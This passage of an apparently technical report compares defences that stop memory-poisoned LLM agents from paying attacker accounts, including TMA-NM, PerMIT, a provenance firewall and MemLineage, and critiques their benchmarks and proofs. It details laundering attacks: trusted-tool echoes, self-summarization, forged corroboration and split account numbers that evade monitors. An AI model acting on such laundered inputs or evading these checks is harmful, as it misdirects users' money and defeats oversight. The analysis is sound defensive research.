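| Tool name | Missed | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| Inputs and the tool's own label, as in SPA | Caught | Missed if `notes` stores the text; caught if SPA does | Missed | Yes |
| The same, with the register untrusted | Caught | As above | Caught | No |
| Stored data as well, as in FIDES's algorithm | Caught | Caught | Missed unless the register reports outside edits | Yes |
| A fixed label for each field, as in ARM, with account numbers untrusted | Caught | Missed if `notes` returns trusted text | Caught | No |
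| The last writer of each value | Caught | Caught if `notes` records where each note came from | Caught | Yes |
| Argument roles, as in PACT, with the register trusted | Caught | Missed if PACT trusts the output of `notes` | Missed | Yes |

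## Requiring endorsement before a tool's output can act

If the firm marks the supplier register as untrusted, the monitor stops the relay but also blocks payments to account numbers that staff entered. It blocks a genuine change of bank that Harlow Printing announces by email, too. Endorsement can release such payments by letting a party entitled to vouch for a value deliberately raise that value's label. In the designs in this section, nothing else may raise it. Formatting the number, saving it, summarising the email or finding the same number in three more emails leaves the label unchanged.

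This is because none of those steps adds evidence that the number is right. A formatter doesn't check who owns a bank account, and one attacker can write any number of emails. An employee who phones the printer does add evidence, and so does a bank that can see the account holder's name. Under this rule, the firm needs to know less about what each tool does to text. It mainly has to decide who may vouch for an account number, and it probably already has a procedure for that if it ever paid bills by hand.

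### The four mechanisms of TMA-NM

Louck calls the monitor built on this principle TMA-NM, for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". It records each item's origin when the agent saves the item to memory, and that origin determines what the item may do. Text from outside may not drive any action. The agent's own writing may inform an answer. Text that the user typed or a trusted tool returned may drive an action.

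The second mechanism keeps the untrusted label on anything derived from untrusted material, including the agent's own summaries. For tools, the monitor applies the call-boundary rule to the arguments and any stored items passed into the call. A tool's result can be trusted only if the tool is on the list of origin-authoritative tools and all of those inputs are trusted.

The third mechanism raises labels through confirmation by at least two independent trusted parties or through the user's approval. To count as independent, the parties must have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and share no data source. Louck gives the example of a company's internal registry and a bank's confirmation service; two services from one vendor would not qualify. The monitor records each party's domain and rejects pairs that share one, but it cannot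 detect when two separate organisations rely on the same data source. Louck leaves that check to outside attestation.

The user's approval names the tool, the value and the amount, and includes a timestamp and a number that never repeats. The monitor makes the payment only if the request matches the approval exactly and nobody has used that approval before. Suppose the bookkeeper approves $480 to the account ending in 4471, and something changes the account to one ending in 9082 before the payment goes out. The request no longer matches the approval, so the monitor blocks the payment.

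Finally, the monitor logs what the agent saved, which labels rose and which actions the monitor allowed or refused. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The log helps the firm work out afterwards who vouched for the number, but it doesn't stop a bad payment.

### The decision, line by line

When the agent requests a consequential action, TMA-NM runs a ten-line algorithm. For example, suppose that only staff can edit bank details in the register, and that the firm's bank will check whether an account belongs to a named business. On Monday the agent reads an email about Harlow Printing's new account and saves the number in memory that the monitor controls. On Friday the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the March invoice. In the first case, the attacker sent the email, which gives an account ending in 9082. In the second, Harlow Printing has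 moved to an account ending in 6120, and staff have phoned the company and updated the register.

| Line | What the monitor does | Forged email (9082) | Genuine change (6120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the value that matters from the request | 9082 | 6120 |
| 2 | Collects the untrusted items behind that value | Monday's note | Monday's note |
| 3 | Allows the action if there are none | Goes on | Goes on |
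| 5 | Collects the independent trusted parties that confirm the value | None: the register has 4471, and the bank finds another account holder | The register and the bank |
| 6 | If there are at least two, raises the items' labels and allows the action | Goes on | Payment allowed |
| 8 | If the user has approved this exact action, uses up the approval and allows it | No approval, goes on | Not reached |
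| 10 | Refuses | Payment refused | Not reached |

Lines 4, 7 and 9 only close the conditions above them. After a refusal, the agent can ask the bookkeeper to approve the payment and then try again.

The monitor treats the two notes differently, even though they have the same label and similar wording, because the register and the bank supply information that the notes don't contain. A forged line in the email such as "confirmed by the bank" has no effect because the monitor counts confirmations by the channel they arrive on.

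If suppliers can again edit their own bank details and the register is on the trusted list, the attacker can relay an account number through the register instead. The monitor then allows the payment at line 3 without consulting the bank or the bookkeeper, because the number did not come from an untrusted item. Only values from such items need confirmation by two parties, so an account number that would need two confirmations in an email needs none when a listed tool returns it.

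Line 3 also depends on the monitor finding every relevant untrusted item. TMA-NM can read the account number exactly because it is an argument of the payment request, but working out which stored text the model took it from is harder. In one set of experiments, Louck's monitor did this by comparing text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade the comparison by disguising the value. For example, an email might give the account number in two halves and leave the model to join them. If the monitor then finds no match, line 2 returns an empty list and line 3 allows the payment. Louck proposes attaching unforgeable tokens to individual values, much as FIDES and CaMeL do, but TMA-NM doesn't include this yet.

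A smaller problem is that the two parties confirm only one value, but line 6 of the published algorithm raises the label of the whole item that contains it. If Monday's note also gave an address for payment slips, the address's label would rise along with the account number's, even though nobody had checked the address.

#### What Louck proves

Louck wrote a simplified model of memory and actions and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. In the 3,270 states reachable under TMA-NM's rule, no untrusted item caused an action without endorsement. When Louck replaced the rule with one based on an item's content or lineage, the program found a three-step violation: save untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it. Turning off origin recording also led to a violation.

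A model this small could miss a failure that needs more slots or sessions, so Louck had the program check that no single step from any state satisfying the safety condition can lead to one that violates it. The claim that this holds for any number of slots relies on an argument worked out by hand.

That argument covers saving an item, paraphrasing it, raising its label and acting on it. It does not cover an outsider changing the records behind a trusted tool. The proof also assumes that labels are correct on arrival, and in the relay the label is wrong from the start. So the relay can succeed without contradicting the proof or the results of Louck's main benchmark, in which no attack got past TMA-NM.

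### The theory behind the rule

The "non-malleable" in the name comes from research on programming languages. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) studies programs that handle both secret and untrusted data. The strictest policy for such programs, noninterference, forbids secrets from affecting public output and untrusted data from affecting trusted data. Few useful programs can meet it. A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right and let a stranger's guess influence that answer. Real programs therefore include deliberate exceptions, called declassification when they make data less secret and endorsement when they make it more trusted. An attacker may try to exploit these exceptions.

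Cecchetti and colleagues combine a restriction on declassification with one on endorsement. Under robust declassification, an attacker can't influence which secrets the program releases. Under transparent endorsement, the program may endorse data only if whoever wrote the data could have read it.

The reason for the second restriction is less obvious, but a faulty login page illustrates it. The page endorses whatever arrives as the guess and compares it with the stored password. If a bug passes in the stored password as the guess, the comparison succeeds, and an attacker who doesn't know the password gets in. The mistake is treating a value the attacker could never have seen as the attacker's guess. In another of their examples, two people submit sealed bids, and one wins by submitting "the other bid plus one" without reading the other bid.

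An invoice agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the firm accepts a change of bank details only if the supplier quotes the reference of its last payment. An attacker who doesn't know the reference writes, "Our last reference is the one on your most recent payment slip." The agent looks up the reference and fills it in, so the check passes.

To define the two restrictions formally, run a program four times, with two possible secrets and two possible inputs from the attacker. Write *t*ᵢⱼ for the record of the run with secret *i* and attack *j*. Leaving aside some uninformative inputs, such as an attack that fails only because the attacker chose it badly, the conditions are

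robust declassification: if *t*₁₁ and *t*₂₁ look the same to the public, so do *t*₁₂ and *t*₂₂;

transparent endorsement: if *t*₁₁ and *t*₁₂ contain the same trusted data, so do *t*₂₁ and *t*₂₂.

In the first condition, the secret varies within each pair. If one attack doesn't reveal which secret the program holds, another attack can't either. In the second, the attack varies within each pair, so changing the secret can't give the attacker more influence over trusted data. Nonmalleable information flow extends both conditions to programs that declassify and endorse in the same run. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program their type checker accepts has this property.

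Louck restates the two conditions for agents. Robust declassification becomes the rule that an attacker who influences only low-integrity data cannot cause a change of authority. Transparent endorsement becomes the rule that only a party trusted on the matter may raise a label, so untrusted data cannot raise its own. These rules are sensible, but they differ from the original conditions. The originals concern secrets and what an author could read, whereas a false account number involves no secret.

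The closest match in the 2017 work is a further requirement in its endorsement rule, that untrusted data must not influence whether an endorsement takes place. For the invoice agent, this means the content of an email must not affect whether the account number is checked. The theorem covers programs that have passed a type checker, and a language model is not one. So TMA-NM takes its idea from the 2017 work, but its support comes from Louck's own model and tests.

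### PerMIT and the untrusted register

Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT removes the list of trusted tools and treats all tool output as untrusted. It also keeps that output away from the model that plans the work. When `find_supplier` returns a record, the planning model receives only a handle, a meaningless identifier that stands for the text. A second model can search the stored text but can't call tools, and its findings also go back to the planning model as handles.

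In the relay, the planning model requests `send_payment` with a handle in place of the account number. This always opens a confirmation gate, which displays the exact value (the number ending in 9082), its source and the user's original instruction. The user, or a language model acting as verifier, then accepts or rejects. If they accept, PerMIT saves a new trusted copy of the number for use with `send_payment` and leaves the original record untrusted. Unlike in TMA-NM's line 6, approving the number therefore does not make the rest of the record trusted.

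The direct echo and the echo across calls both trigger the same endorsement gate, because the formatter's output and the saved note are also untrusted. Disguising a value doesn't bypass the gate. If the planning model writes out an account number itself, the number needs endorsement unless it matches, character for character, something the user typed or approved for that tool.

Two theorems describe what this achieves for a single user. The first, called Action Integrity, guarantees that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. The second compares two runs, *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, in which the user types the same things but the untrusted memory may differ in any way. If the gate displays the same content and receives the same decisions in both, the planning model behaves identically:

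display(*ρ*₁) = display(*ρ*₂) ⟹ behaviour(*ρ*₁) = behaviour(*ρ*₂).

So hidden text can influence the agent only through what appears at the gate. Both theorems hold for runs of any length, and Jiang and colleagues checked the single-user proofs in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorems assume that PerMIT labels text by its source, never alters a stored item and displays values faithfully. They also assume that any approved value is authorised, even if it is incorrect, so both still hold if the bookkeeper accepts 9082 and the money goes to the attacker.

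The tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in an agent's memory to make the agent leak private data later. No attack succeeded when a language model operated the gate, but these verifiers also rejected between 8% and 32% of legitimate requests for three of the agent models. With a gate that accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded on any of the four agent models in the main comparison. Separating the models therefore seems to provide much of the protection in this benchmark. It would protect less against a false account number, which only has to be copied into a payment the user already wants.

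#### Endorsement by vote

PerMIT can also raise a label by vote, but only for entries that many users share. Each approval is a signed record tied to the exact content and tool. Each identity can approve an entry only once, and after enough identities have approved it, other users may use it without confirming it themselves. A rejection that meets the protocol's conditions suspends the process and sends the entry to a panel of later users, who clear or remove it.

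Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a false entry wins approval in one attempt. Suppose the entry needs *N* approvals, the attacker controls *f* identities, and each honest reviewer spots the falsehood with probability at least *q*. Then

P(false entry approved) ≤ (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*) + P(panel clears it).

The first term is the chance that every honest reviewer misses the problem. With ten honest reviewers, it is about 0.1% if each catches half of false entries and about 60% if each catches one in twenty. The panel term also grows as reviewers get worse, and requiring more approvals does not reduce it. For one set of assumed reviewer abilities, Jiang and colleagues put the whole limit at 0.896%, and attacks on a simulated version of the protocol stayed below the theoretical limits.

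The outcome therefore depends on *q*. Reviewers may be good at spotting an instruction to forward private files, but a reviewer who sees only "Harlow Printing, account ending 9082" can't tell whether the account is the right one, and a hundred such reviewers would be no better than one. Voting could work for bank details if the voters were other customers who had each successfully paid Harlow Printing at that account. In the live test, which was closer to the easier case of spotting a suspicious instruction, communities of up to 90 agents built shared notes on telephone support, and none of 12 planted injections won community approval.

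### A firewall for rewritten memories

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, study the common practice of having a model condense what an agent saw into short notes for its memory. In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume a workflow called PM-A011 for future monitor setups, and the condensed note describes this as the user's own workflow. The note contains no malicious wording, but it makes the web page's suggestion look like the user's habit.

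Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall stores each note's source and trust level in fields that the condensing model can't edit. There are six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. For each claim *q* in a note that bears on an action,

authority(*q*) ≤ min authority(*o*) over all the observations *o* that support *q*.

Summarising therefore never adds authority to the information it preserves. Only a recorded event, such as a confirmation by the user, can do that, and it must be tied to the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

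The firewall then compares a claim's authority with the risk of the action. Reading needs at least the external level, and opening a saved workflow needs user history. Payments, emails, deletions and password changes need user confirmation. The supplier register can't authorise a payment by itself, even if every record in it is clean, because its level, "trusted tool", is two below user confirmation.

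Xu and colleagues apply that level only to the authenticated envelope, the proof of which tool answered, and not to the content inside. If a trusted tool reads external data, its output takes the trust level of that data. The platform still has to know that the data was external, and the firm has the same difficulty with its register.

A relay attack might still succeed if the confirmation covers a name. The firewall can match different descriptions of the same target using a mapping the platform maintains. Suppose the bookkeeper confirms a payment to "Harlow Printing" and the platform looks up the matching account in the register. Whoever changed the register has changed which account the confirmation covers. Confirming the account number avoids this.

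In tests with notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 synthetic attacks succeeded without a defence. With the firewall, none succeeded, and all 12 confirmed legitimate actions went through. None of the attacks had a recorded confirmation, and the firewall refuses risky actions without one, so its success against them is not very surprising. Comparisons between partial versions are more informative, because they show that the firewall's two parts are only useful together. With clearer notes but no check on actions, 29 of 30 attacks still succeeded on notes from a smaller model. The check without reliable source records stopped the attacks but also refused every legitimate action in that set.

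The guarantee has a short proof sketch but no machine-checked proof, and it assumes that the source, confirmation and risk records are intact. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

### What one approval covers

All three designs let the user release a payment, but the approvals differ in scope.

| Design | What one approval covers | Can the agent reuse it? | When the source of a value is unclear |
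|---|---|---|---|
| Louck's TMA-NM | One tool, value and amount | No | Allows the action if it finds no untrusted item behind the value |
| PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues | One exact value with one tool | Yes, with no time limit | Requires an approval unless the value matches an approved or typed one |
| The firewall of Xu and colleagues | One user, target and type of risk, within a stated scope | Depends on the scope | Goes by the least trusted item that could be the source |

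PerMIT's reusable approvals save the bookkeeper from confirming Harlow Printing's number every month, but they leave some room for misuse because an approval isn't tied to a particular argument of the tool. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice whose invoice number is the attacker's bank account number, and the bookkeeper approves it as a payment reference. PerMIT would then accept the same digits in the account field. The attacker would still have to get the planning model to put them there, or rely on it making a mistake. Argument roles like PACT's would prevent this misuse. TMA-NM's approvals can't be reused because each covers a single payment, so the bookkeeper has to approve again next month unless two trusted parties confirm the number.

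None of the designs specifies how the bookkeeper should check the number. In the relay, PerMIT's gate would accurately display 9082, the request to pay the March invoice, and the supplier register as the source. A bookkeeper who approves because the number came from the register is trusting the tool by its name, just as the original monitor did, and a language model at the gate could easily do the same. To get further evidence, the bookkeeper would have to call Harlow Printing on a phone number that the firm had before the record changed.

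## What the echo experiments show and whether the comparison was fair

Of the work discussed here, only Louck's preprint measures how often an echo gets past several kinds of defence. Its benchmark, MEM-INV-Bench, is the main evidence that TMA-NM stops echoes and that competing approaches don't. Louck wrote the attacks, TMA-NM and the competing defences, so the comparison's value depends on how closely those competing defences resemble the real systems.

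### What the benchmark tests

MEM-INV-Bench consists of invented tasks in 12 fields, such as payroll, procurement, travel and healthcare. The agent can take five types of consequential action: paying, wiring money, buying, changing a setting and sending data. The attacker has already placed an item with a false value, such as the wrong payee, in the agent's memory. An attack succeeds if the model proposes the attacker's action and the defence allows it.

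The main study used eight models: two from OpenAI (GPT-5 Chat and GPT-4o mini), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and one each from Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer models have since superseded all eight. Each model faced the three laundering channels described earlier and a direct attack, in which nothing hides where the poisoned item came from. With 24 runs per model, there were 192 runs of each attack. Most succeeded against an agent with no defence:

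| Attack | Success, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84% | 67% and 100% |
| Self-summarization | 74% | 58% and 100% |
| Trusted-tool echo | 68% | 62% and 83% |
| Manufactured corroboration | 61% | 33% and 67% |

Overall, the agents acted on laundered values less often than on openly poisoned ones. An attacker launders a value to get it past a defence, so the undefended rates are only a starting point. Louck then compared five classes of defence, counting no defence as one of them:

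| Defence | When it allows an action | Direct attack | Average of the three laundering channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 84% | 68% |
| Trust scoring | Any supporting item looks harmless, or at least two items give the same value | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | No supporting item has a surviving link to an untrusted source | 0% | 47% |
| Capability-based | Always, for values from memory, because it assumes that memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
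| TMA-NM | The value has no untrusted origin, or someone entitled to endorse it has done so | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that independent trusted parties had confirmed, so TMA-NM didn't reach zero allowed attacks by refusing everything. It allowed none of the 192 echo attacks (95% confidence interval 0 to 2.0%).

Trust scoring and the capability baseline have the same laundering average as no defence at all. The 47% for lineage results from allowing every self-summarization and echo attack that the agent attempted and blocking every corroboration attack, since (74 + 68 + 0) / 3 ≈ 47. On each channel, a baseline seems to have either blocked everything or changed nothing. Louck reports the same pattern channel by channel and presents it as confirming the theory's predictions. But the rules are so simple that a reader could work out most of these results from them and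 the undefended rates. The models affect only how often an agent tries to act on the false value.

### Changing the default for unknown lineage

A lineage system needs a default for items whose source it can't determine. Louck's lineage baseline allows them. An obvious objection is that a stricter default would have stopped the attacks, so Louck tried one on three models:

| | Allow by default | Deny by default | TMA-NM |
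|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-summarization attacks that succeeded | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Echo attacks that succeeded | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Corroboration attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate actions allowed, source known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate actions allowed, source unclear | 100% | 0% | 100% |

This test is the most informative in the preprint because only one setting changes between the first two columns. When an agent rewrites an email as its own note, the link to the email disappears, leaving the note without a source, so denying by default blocks the payment. When the formatter returns the attacker's account number, the record shows a link to the formatter. That link is accurate and the formatter is trusted, so the default never applies. Denying by default also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

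The echo result depends on which links the system records. The baseline links the number to the formatter but evidently not to the email that went into the formatter. TMA-NM catches the echo because its call-boundary rule gives a tool's result the label of its inputs, which connects the number to the email. A lineage system that recorded the inputs of each call would also trace the number to the email and could refuse the payment too.

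Louck accepts that a lineage scheme could stop the echo if it carried unforgeable tokens tied to each value's origin, but says such a scheme would no longer be deciding by the derivation link and would be a version of TMA-NM. So the disagreement is partly about what "lineage" means. If it means deciding by the last tool that handled a value, lineage can't stop an echo. If it means a full record of what each value came from, including what went into each tool, this test doesn't show that lineage fails.

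### Tuning the content judge

Louck also tested whether a better-tuned content inspector would have done well. A language model scored each memory item from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the defence used a threshold to decide which items to block. The test used three models, each judging its own memory, with 81 laundering attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Threshold for blocking | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
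|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

No setting stopped every attack and still allowed any legitimate work. Louck attributes this to laundered and legitimate items both reading as harmless. This fits the earlier argument that the same account number can come from either the printer or an attacker.

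The judge still did much better than the trust-scoring baseline. At a threshold of 75, it blocked no legitimate actions and let through less than half as many attacks as at 100. The trust-scoring rule in the main study stopped no laundering. The two tests used different sets of models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference isn't surprising. The trust-scoring rule accepts a value if even one supporting item looks harmless, or if two items agree, so an attacker only needs to plant the same false number twice. Louck modelled the rule on a published memory system called SuperLocalMemory. For a firm choosing a content inspector today, the threshold test is a better guide than the 68% in the main comparison.

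### Longer runs and a working memory product

In the main study the model proposes a single action, but two further tests are closer to ordinary use. In the first, agents run the loop described at the beginning, where they look things up and then pay or send. Undefended agents acted on the poisoned value in 61.7% of those episodes, and agents with TMA-NM never did.

The second test used Mem0, a memory framework that developers already use in agents. When an agent saves something, Mem0 has a language model extract the facts and may rewrite or merge them. TMA-NM kept its labels in a separate record, so the rewriting didn't affect them. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without TMA-NM, and the one failure was a formatting error by the model.

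These results support the claim that origin labels can survive several turns and a real memory store. They are weaker evidence about echoes, because Louck doesn't describe any tool in the loop as returning what the agent passed in. The tools are untrusted lookups, a trusted registry, and tools for paying or sending. The rewriting in Mem0 resembles self-summarization. Louck also reports no results for the competing defences in either test.

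Louck re-created four published attacks to reduce the dependence on attacks of Louck's own design. Undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 38.2% of runs, and TMA-NM stopped all 1,152 attempts. One of the four, from *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), uses a single untrusted tool result, such as a crafted email, to plant an instruction that stays dormant until the user discusses something sensitive. This attack succeeded in 78% of undefended runs. Although the attack ideas came from other people, Louck rebuilt them in the same test software and used the same baselines.

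### Theorems T1 to T3

The experiments accompany three theorems about the small formal model described earlier.

- **T1:** A defence that decides from an item's content, or from a lineage link that depends on its content, lets some laundering attack through.
- **T2:** The monitor must record an item's origin when the agent saves it.
- **T3:** Recording the origin, and raising a label only through independent trusted parties or the user's approval, is enough to prevent every violation.

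The software checks that Louck ran on this model support the three theorems to different degrees.

T3 has the firmest support, because the software checked all 3,270 reachable states. Only its extension to any number of slots and sessions depends on a step-by-step argument made by hand. For example, saving only fills an empty slot, and paraphrasing changes only fields that the rule doesn't use. A separate exhaustive check of the monitor's actual code covered 120 configurations of the action rule and 64 sets of confirming parties.

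T1 covers every defence that uses only content and links, but the software produced only one attack, the three-step paraphrasing attack described earlier. The general claim also needs the argument that paraphrasing can make a poisoned item look the same as a legitimate one to any such defence. As literally stated, T1 has an exception, because laundering never fools a defence that refuses everything, such as the content judge at a threshold of 0. The theorem is about defences that also let useful work through.

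T2 shows that turning off origin recording makes TMA-NM unsafe. It doesn't rule out a safe design that determines origins in some other way, so Louck limits the result to "within the model".

The theorems also apply less directly to echoes than to summaries, because no step in the hand argument is a tool call. An echo is safe under T3 only if the monitor has already labeled the tool's result correctly. The theorem assumes that label, which the call-boundary rule supplies for a direct echo.

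### Does the capability baseline represent CaMeL and FIDES?

The capability baseline stands in for CaMeL and FIDES. Because it treats everything in memory as trusted, it allows a false account number however the number got there. It did just as badly on the direct attack, in which no tool echoed anything, so passing the value through a trusted tool made no difference. Its 68% therefore measures what happens when an agent stores values without labels.

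Jiang and colleagues, who designed PerMIT, object that these failures concern the configuration Louck evaluated, and aren't evidence that every deployment of CaMeL, FIDES or similar systems would fail under the same attacks. Louck, whose paper came out first, anticipates complaints of this kind. He describes each baseline as the strongest faithful version of its class, and the clean memory as the "best-case assumption" for the capability approach. He adds that no threshold could fix a defence with this blind spot.

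But assuming clean memory helps a defence only when the memory is clean, and here the attacker has poisoned it.

Louck's reading has some support. The FIDES experiments never carried labels from one task to the next, and Aun and colleagues found that CaMeL keeps no record of earlier calls. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also describes FIDES as dropping its labels at the end of each run. A developer who attached an ordinary, unlabelled memory to either system could well end up with something like Louck's baseline.

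The published FIDES algorithm labels stored data, so a developer who followed it would not end up with unlabelled memory. Within a single run, CaMeL and FIDES both take a call's inputs into account, which is how TMA-NM catches a direct echo. If the agent reads the forged email, formats the number and pays in one session, both systems should therefore refuse the payment as reliably as TMA-NM does. Jiang and colleagues are right about the limits of this result, though they too have a competing system to promote. The benchmark is a good reason not to combine either system with unlabelled memory, but it doesn't show that either is weak against echoes.

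### How the lineage baseline differs from MemLineage

MemLineage is the system behind Louck's lineage baseline. It signs every item in an agent's memory, keeps the signatures in a log that exposes tampering, and records which earlier items influenced each new one. Every such link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust, and a new item *c* receives

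trust(*c*) = max trust(*p*), over the earlier items *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*.

An item therefore takes the trust level of the least trusted source linked to it more strongly than the threshold *τ*. If no link is that strong, the item counts as trusted. Before a payment or another sensitive action, a gate checks the items that support the action and blocks it if any of them derives from an external source.

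The weights can come from a second language model that judges how much one item influenced another. Ouyang and Hou show how this can fail over a series of rewrites. Suppose the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the weight before it, so that the *K*th link has the weight

*w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(*K* − 1).

The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22. With *τ* at 0.3, the system loses the connection there and treats the attacker's text as trusted.

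Louck's baseline fails on self-summarization in much the same way. However, Ouyang and Hou's main tests don't use a judge. They give a weight of 1 to every item that was in the model's context when it wrote the note. In one test, the agent summarized an outside document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. The summary still had the external label, and the gate blocked the email the attacker wanted. Louck claims in the appendix to give the lineage baseline "perfect edges", which is hard to reconcile with a summary that has lost its link. The 78% for self-summarization seems to apply to MemLineage with a judge that attackers can fool, or with an unrecorded influence, and not to the version in its main tests.

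Ouyang and Hou tested those weaknesses themselves. The default version allowed the attack when the agent omitted the source, when an attacker weakened the link, and when the text went through five rewrites. Stricter settings blocked all three. The setting that denies sensitive actions based on items without a recorded source also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had saved a reminder directly. Louck found the same kind of drawback with deny-by-default.

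The difference is larger in a second study by Louck, which varied how obvious the planted text's purpose was. The lineage baseline allowed 24.4% of the blatant attacks. Louck explains that lineage allows actions based on a malicious memory as long as its source is correctly recorded, but MemLineage's gate is meant to refuse actions based on external memories. The lineage baseline also gave no protection against the re-created Trojan Hippo attack, because the attacker's address didn't conflict with anything in a registry. MemLineage should refuse that address because it came from an external email, whether or not it conflicts with a registry entry.

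The published evidence doesn't settle how MemLineage would handle an echo. Ouyang and Hou call the results of audited tools "semi-trusted" and note that an attacker may influence a result if the tool takes in the attacker's content. An operator can also specify which sources may set each argument, and could bar the formatter's output from choosing a payee. But the four-level scale has no level for semi-trusted items, and none of the three attacks in their main comparison is an echo. The gate should refuse the payment if the email is still recorded as an influence when the agent saves the formatted number, but it might allow the payment if the number is recorded as originating with the tool, with no link to an earlier item.

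MemLineage's results are no stronger as evidence than Louck's. Its main comparison is a scripted simulation without a live model, so it shows only that the code follows its rules. In live tests of the two-session workflow with GPT-5.3 Codex, the attack succeeded in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. In another test, with six banking cases and a deliberately gullible agent, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed only two of the six tasks when the gate refused the attacker's payment, but four when the gate replaced the attacker's payee with one from a trusted bill.

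### What TMA-NM received from the test software

TMA-NM had an advantage over the baselines in the main study. It received each memory item with the correct origin, and items echoed by a trusted tool were already labeled untrusted. The 0% result therefore shows that TMA-NM refuses to act on items already labeled untrusted. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can detect an echo on its own.

This gap is small for a direct echo, because the monitor sees the arguments of every call and can easily apply the call-boundary rule. It is much wider for the invoice agent's `notes` tool, which keeps text between calls where the monitor can't label it, and for a supplier register that outsiders can edit. The benchmark's "trusted-tool echo" is a single category, and the preprint doesn't describe the tools behind it, so the 0% can't be assumed to cover all three attacks described in this report.

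A fairer comparison would give every defence the same information about which text went into which tool. Lineage and capability systems would then also have a chance to recognise the echo.

### The repeated 67% results

Nearly three-quarters of the undefended results are exact thirds, which is odd. Of the 32 results, one for each model and attack, 19 are 67%, meaning 16 successes in 24 runs, and another four are 33% or 100%. The result is 67% for all four attacks on both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

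Chance would rarely produce this. Even if the true success rate were two-thirds everywhere, 24 independent runs would give exactly 16 successes only about 17% of the time, or in five or six of the 32 cases. A simpler explanation is that each figure comes from a few scenarios that Louck ran repeatedly. If there were three scenarios with eight runs each, and the attack always succeeded in two of them and never in the third, the success rate would be 67%.

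The Mem0 test fits this explanation. Louck states that the test used two attack scenarios, with eight trials of each on six models, and the undefended success rate was exactly 50%. One scenario always working and the other never working would produce that rate, but so would other combinations. For the main study, the preprint reports the number of runs but not the number of distinct scenarios for each figure. The released code and logs should make this easy to check.

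If the explanation is right, the confidence intervals are too narrow, because repeating a scenario adds much less information than testing a new one. Three scenarios on eight models make 24 distinct combinations. With no successes in 24, the method that gave Louck an upper limit of 2.0% gives about 14%, and even that doesn't account for the similarity between the scenarios.

The uncertainty matters most for the undefended rates. A different set of scenarios could easily raise or lower the 68% for echoes. TMA-NM's 0% is less sensitive because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time it receives the right label. Rerunning the same scenarios would therefore add almost no evidence, but one new scenario in which the monitor assigns the wrong label could raise the rate above 0%.

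### Independent checks so far

Louck has released the code, the benchmark data and the formal models, which is more than many preprints in this field offer, but no one else appears to have repeated the experiments yet. Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, an entry in a public catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, confirms that the repository contains synthetic scenarios, logged results and tests of the monitor. Promptfoo did not rerun the experiments, and its entry lists no independent reproduction.

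Later papers have begun to cite the result without testing it. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) repeats Louck's claim that no defence based on content or lineage is sound under laundering, but it studies a different problem. When a conversation grows long, agents often replace it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Origin labels can show that each remaining message came from the user, but not that all the messages are there and in order. If the bookkeeper asks for a payment and then cancels it, and compaction drops the cancellation, the genuine payment request would remain with a correct label. The paper's gate requires the user's complete sequence of messages.

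The weakness in self-summarization has better independent support than the echo attack, because Xu and colleagues demonstrated that weakness in their own tests, and so did Ouyang and Hou. Neither team tested a trusted tool echoing its input. The echo's mechanism is simple enough that few people would doubt it, but its success rates against different defences still come from one author's benchmark.

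### An experiment that could settle the dispute

An independent tester could resolve most of this by running the real systems. Aun and colleagues have run attacks on CaMeL's published interpreter, Microsoft has put FIDES into its Agent Framework, and Ouyang and Hou have announced the release of MemLineage's source code. The tester would run each system twice, once as its developers supply it and once with labels that stay attached to items in memory. The first run would test Louck's claim about existing systems, and the second would test Jiang and colleagues' objection.

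All the systems should receive the same tool calls, arguments and stored items, and work out their own labels. The tools should include a formatter that repeats its input, a notes service that returns text in a later session, and a register that outsiders can edit, with separate results for each. Every attack needs a harmless counterpart in which the tool returns the same kind of text from a legitimate source, because otherwise a system could score well by refusing everything. A hundred different scenarios run twice each would be more useful than three run many times. The attackers should know which defence they face and adapt to it.

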